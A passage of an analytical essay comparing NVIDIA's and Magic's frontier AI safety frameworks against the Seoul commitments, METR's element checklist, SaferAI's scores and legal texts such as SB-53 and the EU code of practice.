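If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA promises to restrict access to its weights "initially" to essential staff and to apply rigorous security. It doesn't name a security standard. It also sets no conditions for lifting the restriction, so it could later make the weights available for public download.

NVIDIA also plans to limit fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models, so that users can't easily train away a model's refusals. The limit makes sense for customers who work inside NVIDIA's software, but someone with a copy of the weights could fine-tune the model with other software.

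The language on stopping development is weaker. Simkin and colleagues mention "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but don't specify what would make a pause necessary. The framework gives separate risk management teams the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. That authority is useful, but the framework doesn't specify when the teams must use it.

If serious misuse emerged after release, NVIDIA could return to an earlier version of the model or stop offering it. As a last resort, it "can" consider removing the model from the market altogether or deleting it. Either step would end the danger from a hosted model, but with an open model it would only stop new downloads from NVIDIA.

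METR didn't list NVIDIA among the companies with conditions for halting development in its March 2025 edition, but it did in the December 2025 edition, quoting the sentence about pausing as evidence. That seems generous, because the sentence contains no condition beyond "when necessary". In December, METR also added NVIDIA to its list of frameworks with accountability measures. It found no conditions for halting deployment in NVIDIA's framework in either edition.

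### Has NVIDIA changed the document?

NVIDIA might have strengthened its text between the two editions, since the available copy is labelled "Applicable from August 2025". METR might instead have read the same text more favourably the second time. No earlier or later version has been found to show which explanation is right.

The surviving evidence suggests that at least some passages changed little. In March 2025, METR quoted NVIDIA's promises on weights, fine-tuning and regular updates in the same words as the August copy and cited the same page numbers. It also listed the same four hazards and the same three criteria for risk categories. A later copy of METR's web list has an update field for four other companies' frameworks but none for NVIDIA's. This evidence doesn't cover the scoring formula or the sentence about pausing, so NVIDIA could have added or rewritten either in August.

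## Do the two documents meet the commitments?

One way to check a framework is to look for the sentence in which the company commits to each Seoul promise. That sentence then has to pass two tests. The company must say that it will do something, not only that it might, and an outsider with all the facts must be able to tell whether it did. Microsoft comes close to passing both. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, and its framework aims to bring every model's risk down to "medium". NVIDIA's clause about pausing development "when necessary" fails the second test.

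In the table below, "met" means yes to both questions. "Partly met" means that the company addresses the promise but omits or is vague about something the promise asks for, and "absent" means there is no such undertaking. Magic's marks are based on the extracts that METR quotes from its policy, so a clause that METR left out could improve them. Promise VII, to publish, has no row because it is a matter of conduct.

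| Promise | Magic | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during development | Partly met. Magic promises tests before it releases a model that beats the coding frontier, but had not written them when it published | Met. NVIDIA assesses products from the design stage and tests them before release |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Partly met. Specific examples for four threats, which Magic calls illustrative | Absent. Scores decide who must approve a model, and no score rules one out |
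| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risk below the thresholds | Partly met. A few safeguards and security measures, with the full set to follow | Partly met. Many possible controls and a way to estimate their effect, but no level to keep the risk under |
| IV. State what happens at a threshold | Partly met. A halt if tests aren't ready and a possible pause at a red line, but no explicit promise to withhold a model if mitigations fail | Partly met, barely. A pause "when necessary" and possible withdrawal |
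| V. Keep investing in these abilities | Partly met. A promise to develop evaluations with experts | Met. NVIDIA maintains and publishes testing tools |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Met. Engineers report to the leadership and board | Met. Named approvers for the riskier categories, and risk teams that can intervene |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Partly met. Advisers and experts give input | Partly met. Outsiders contribute to tools and hazard lists |

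NVIDIA has more promises marked "met" than Magic, but I wouldn't give the count much weight, because NVIDIA is weakest on promises II and IV, the ones that could stop a company from releasing something dangerous. Without a threshold, promise IV never takes effect.

NVIDIA deserves its mark for assessment. Simkin and colleagues want frontier models to be stress-tested and red-teamed fairly often during development. To make this practical, they suggest that engineers run quick assessments at 50% confidence while a model is changing fast, then assess it at 95–99% confidence for the model card. That seems fine for watching general trends, but a quick assessment could miss a dangerous ability that appeared between two full ones.

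NVIDIA argues that it has too many kinds of model to map specific mitigations to specific risks, so engineering teams choose their own. The options include identity checks on heavy users, gradual release to wider audiences, safety drills, and warnings to other developers through NVIDIA's security bulletin. This list is much fuller than Magic's. But promise III commits a company to explaining how it will keep risk within its thresholds, and a list of options doesn't meet that promise if a team may choose the weakest one.

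Promise VIII should be the easiest to keep, because the words "if at all" let a company report that outsiders play no part. Magic's policy provides for external advisers, and Jack Clark reported that Magic had consulted METR on it. NVIDIA consulted stakeholders when it compiled its hazard repository, and volunteers add attacks to its Garak scanner. Neither company says whether outsiders will test its models for severe risks before release or check that it follows its framework. Other signatories do better on compliance. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quotes, provides for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year, and G42 promises an annual external review of its framework.

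### METR's nine elements

METR built its checklist from nine elements that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, which it described in August 2024. In March 2025 it looked for the same elements in nine newer policies, and it repeated the exercise in December. A company gets credit for an element if its policy contains relevant text.

| Element | Magic, both editions | NVIDIA, March 2025 | NVIDIA, December 2025 |
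|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Model weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | No | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full capability elicitation | No | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Updating the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

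Magic ranked eighth of the twelve companies in both editions, with seven elements. NVIDIA and Cohere tied for last in March, with three elements each. By December NVIDIA had five, the same as the Korean company Naver and one more than Cohere.

The method favours policies that resemble the original three. NVIDIA adapted a general product-safety process, so it was likely to lose marks for design as well as substance. This doesn't excuse the missing thresholds, which are part of the Seoul commitments in any case. But it may explain why NVIDIA can do well on assessment in a promise-by-promise check and still get no credit from METR for the timing of evaluations. NVIDIA describes testing before release but doesn't set out the kind of schedule METR was looking for, such as Microsoft's reassessment at least every six months.

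METR doesn't explain why NVIDIA gained two marks, but other changes in the table make it more likely that METR read NVIDIA's framework differently than that NVIDIA rewrote it. Between the editions, Cohere gained credit for deployment mitigations and Meta for the timing of evaluations. Yet in December METR was still quoting a Cohere framework that Cohere calls its "first published version" and a Meta framework that Meta calls its "first iteration". So METR evidently changed its mind about texts that had not changed, or not enough for the companies to call them new. xAI's marks also changed, but xAI had replaced its draft with a finished framework.

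The accountability mark seems right to me, whatever the reason for it. The mark for halting development shows the limit of marking elements as present or absent. NVIDIA's phrase about pausing gets the same credit as G42's clause, which requires G42 to pause further capabilities development if it can't reach the required level of security.

Magic's missing mark for elicitation matters because its policy starts from a test score, and a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability could delay every later step. METR describes its comparison as descriptive, makes no recommendations, and notes that companies may cover some elements of accountability in separate policies.

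### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI set a much harder test in December 2025. They based 65 weighted criteria on risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve frameworks on each. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. An imaginary company that matched the best existing performance on every criterion would score only 51%, which is the study's "peer ceiling".

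| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The headline results name only the highest and lowest scorers, so they show only that Magic and NVIDIA scored between 8% and 34%. The study's appendices give each company's scores and the reasons for them. Every company, including these two, scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Neither Magic nor NVIDIA documents a post resembling a dedicated executive risk officer; only Anthropic does.

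In the standard behind the scores, Stelling and colleagues want companies to measure both how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. When danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching one, and if they can't, the company pauses. Magic's coding threshold is something like the first measurement, but Magic has no measure of whether its safeguards are good enough. NVIDIA has something like the second in its hazard formula, but doesn't set a level that the result must reach. A framework that combined the two would be better than either company's current one.

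Several of the study's broader criticisms also apply to these two documents. The study finds that companies often promise to develop mitigations later instead of specifying them in advance, which describes Magic's policy well. It also finds that companies use discretionary language for important steps such as pausing, as NVIDIA does.

NVIDIA evidently knew what outside reviewers were looking for, so it can't easily dismiss the standard as foreign to its work. Simkin and colleagues cite an earlier SaferAI framework for rating AI developers when they introduce their five risk categories and again in support of stress tests. They also cite METR's 2024 report beside their promise to restrict access to model weights.

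Neither comparison can show whether a company does what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues list this among their limitations. They also note that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could raise its score considerably by copying its competitors' best clauses, without running any new tests. Conversely, one with careful engineers but little detail in its public document would score badly. A low score of this kind may matter more for NVIDIA, which has mature safety processes for products like self-driving cars, than for a start-up whose policy is mostly about work it has yet to do.

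### How much should a company without a frontier model have to write?

Both companies have a reasonable defence. The Seoul commitments apply to frontier models, and NVIDIA stated that it was not developing any. Magic was well behind the frontier when it wrote its policy, so it would have learned little from expensive tests. A long document of procedures that were not yet needed would not have improved safety.

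This is a good excuse for missing evaluations, but I find it much less convincing for missing thresholds. Writing down what level of danger would be intolerable takes little work, and it is most useful before a company has a valuable model that it wants to release. Magic did it with a small staff, and although its examples are imperfect, readers can argue with them.

Other companies in a similar position wrote more. METR groups Magic with G42 and Microsoft as companies that postpone intensive evaluations and had not yet trained and deployed frontier models. The G42 and Microsoft frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements. Both companies are far larger than Magic, so the comparison is a little unfair to it, but a lack of staff is unlikely to explain why NVIDIA wrote less.

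NVIDIA's defence also depends on its models staying behind the frontier, but its coalition to build "open frontier models" suggests that it intends them to catch up. If the coalition succeeds, NVIDIA will need thresholds before it publishes the models' weights.

### What the companies have done since

Magic published its policy before it joined the list, which is earlier than the commitments required. NVIDIA apparently missed the Paris deadline by at least a week or two, a minor delay for a company that had joined only three days before the deadline.

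Magic had apparently not revised its policy by December 2025. METR gives version numbers for the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not for Magic's. METR's quotations from Magic's policy also match those of March 2025.

The lack of revision is informative because passing the coding thresholds would oblige Magic to add evaluations to the policy. If the policy still had no such evaluations in December 2025, then one of these was probably true:

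- no Magic model had passed the thresholds at the end of a training run;
- a model had passed them, and Magic had stopped substantial development;
- Magic had broken its own policy.

The first seems the most likely given how far behind Magic was in 2024, but it would mean that Magic's models were still well short of the best coding models more than a year later. METR's grouping of Magic with companies that had yet to train and deploy a frontier model supports this, but only weakly, since METR used the same sentence in March and may not have checked again.

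Neither METR nor SaferAI tracks Magic's releases or training runs, so their comparisons don't show whether Magic has since released a model, run dangerous capability evaluations or kept training frontier models. The most useful new evidence would be a published LiveCodeBench score for Magic's best model. If the score were above 50% and Magic had kept developing the model without adding dangerous capability evaluations to its policy, that would be strong evidence that it had broken its promise.

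Simkin and colleagues say that NVIDIA reports the results of its risk evaluations in its model cards. If NVIDIA applies the framework to its recent Nemotron models, their cards should contain at least some of the following: the model risk score, the hazards engineers identified, the residual risk after controls, and results from Garak or WMDP. METR and SaferAI compared frameworks, not model cards, so their findings don't show whether NVIDIA applies its framework in this way.

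A model card without any test for severe risks would not prove a breach of the commitments. NVIDIA could place a Nemotron model in a low risk category, or point out that it isn't a frontier model by NVIDIA's own definition. The omission would still be a bad sign, because a company that takes weapons risks seriously has little reason to leave such results out of the document its customers read, unless publishing them would help an attacker.

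On 29 September 2026 NVIDIA also signed a voluntary White House accord. The accord adds to NVIDIA's Seoul commitments but creates no legal duty, and it is too recent to show how the company behaves.

Binding law might eventually do more, if it applies to Magic and NVIDIA. METR compares the company frameworks with passages from California's SB-53 and the EU's code of practice, but it doesn't determine which companies the law and the code cover. It also warns that a gap between a framework and a legal requirement doesn't necessarily mean a company has broken the law. Neither comparison includes a ruling or official statement that places Magic or NVIDIA within the scope of SB-53 or the EU's rules.

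The legal texts provide useful models for what the two documents lack. SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. NVIDIA's hazard formula has no equivalent, but NVIDIA could add this one in a sentence. The EU code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so Magic would have to turn its illustrative levels into ones its engineers could test. NVIDIA's document also lacks the version number and list of changes that the code requires with each update.
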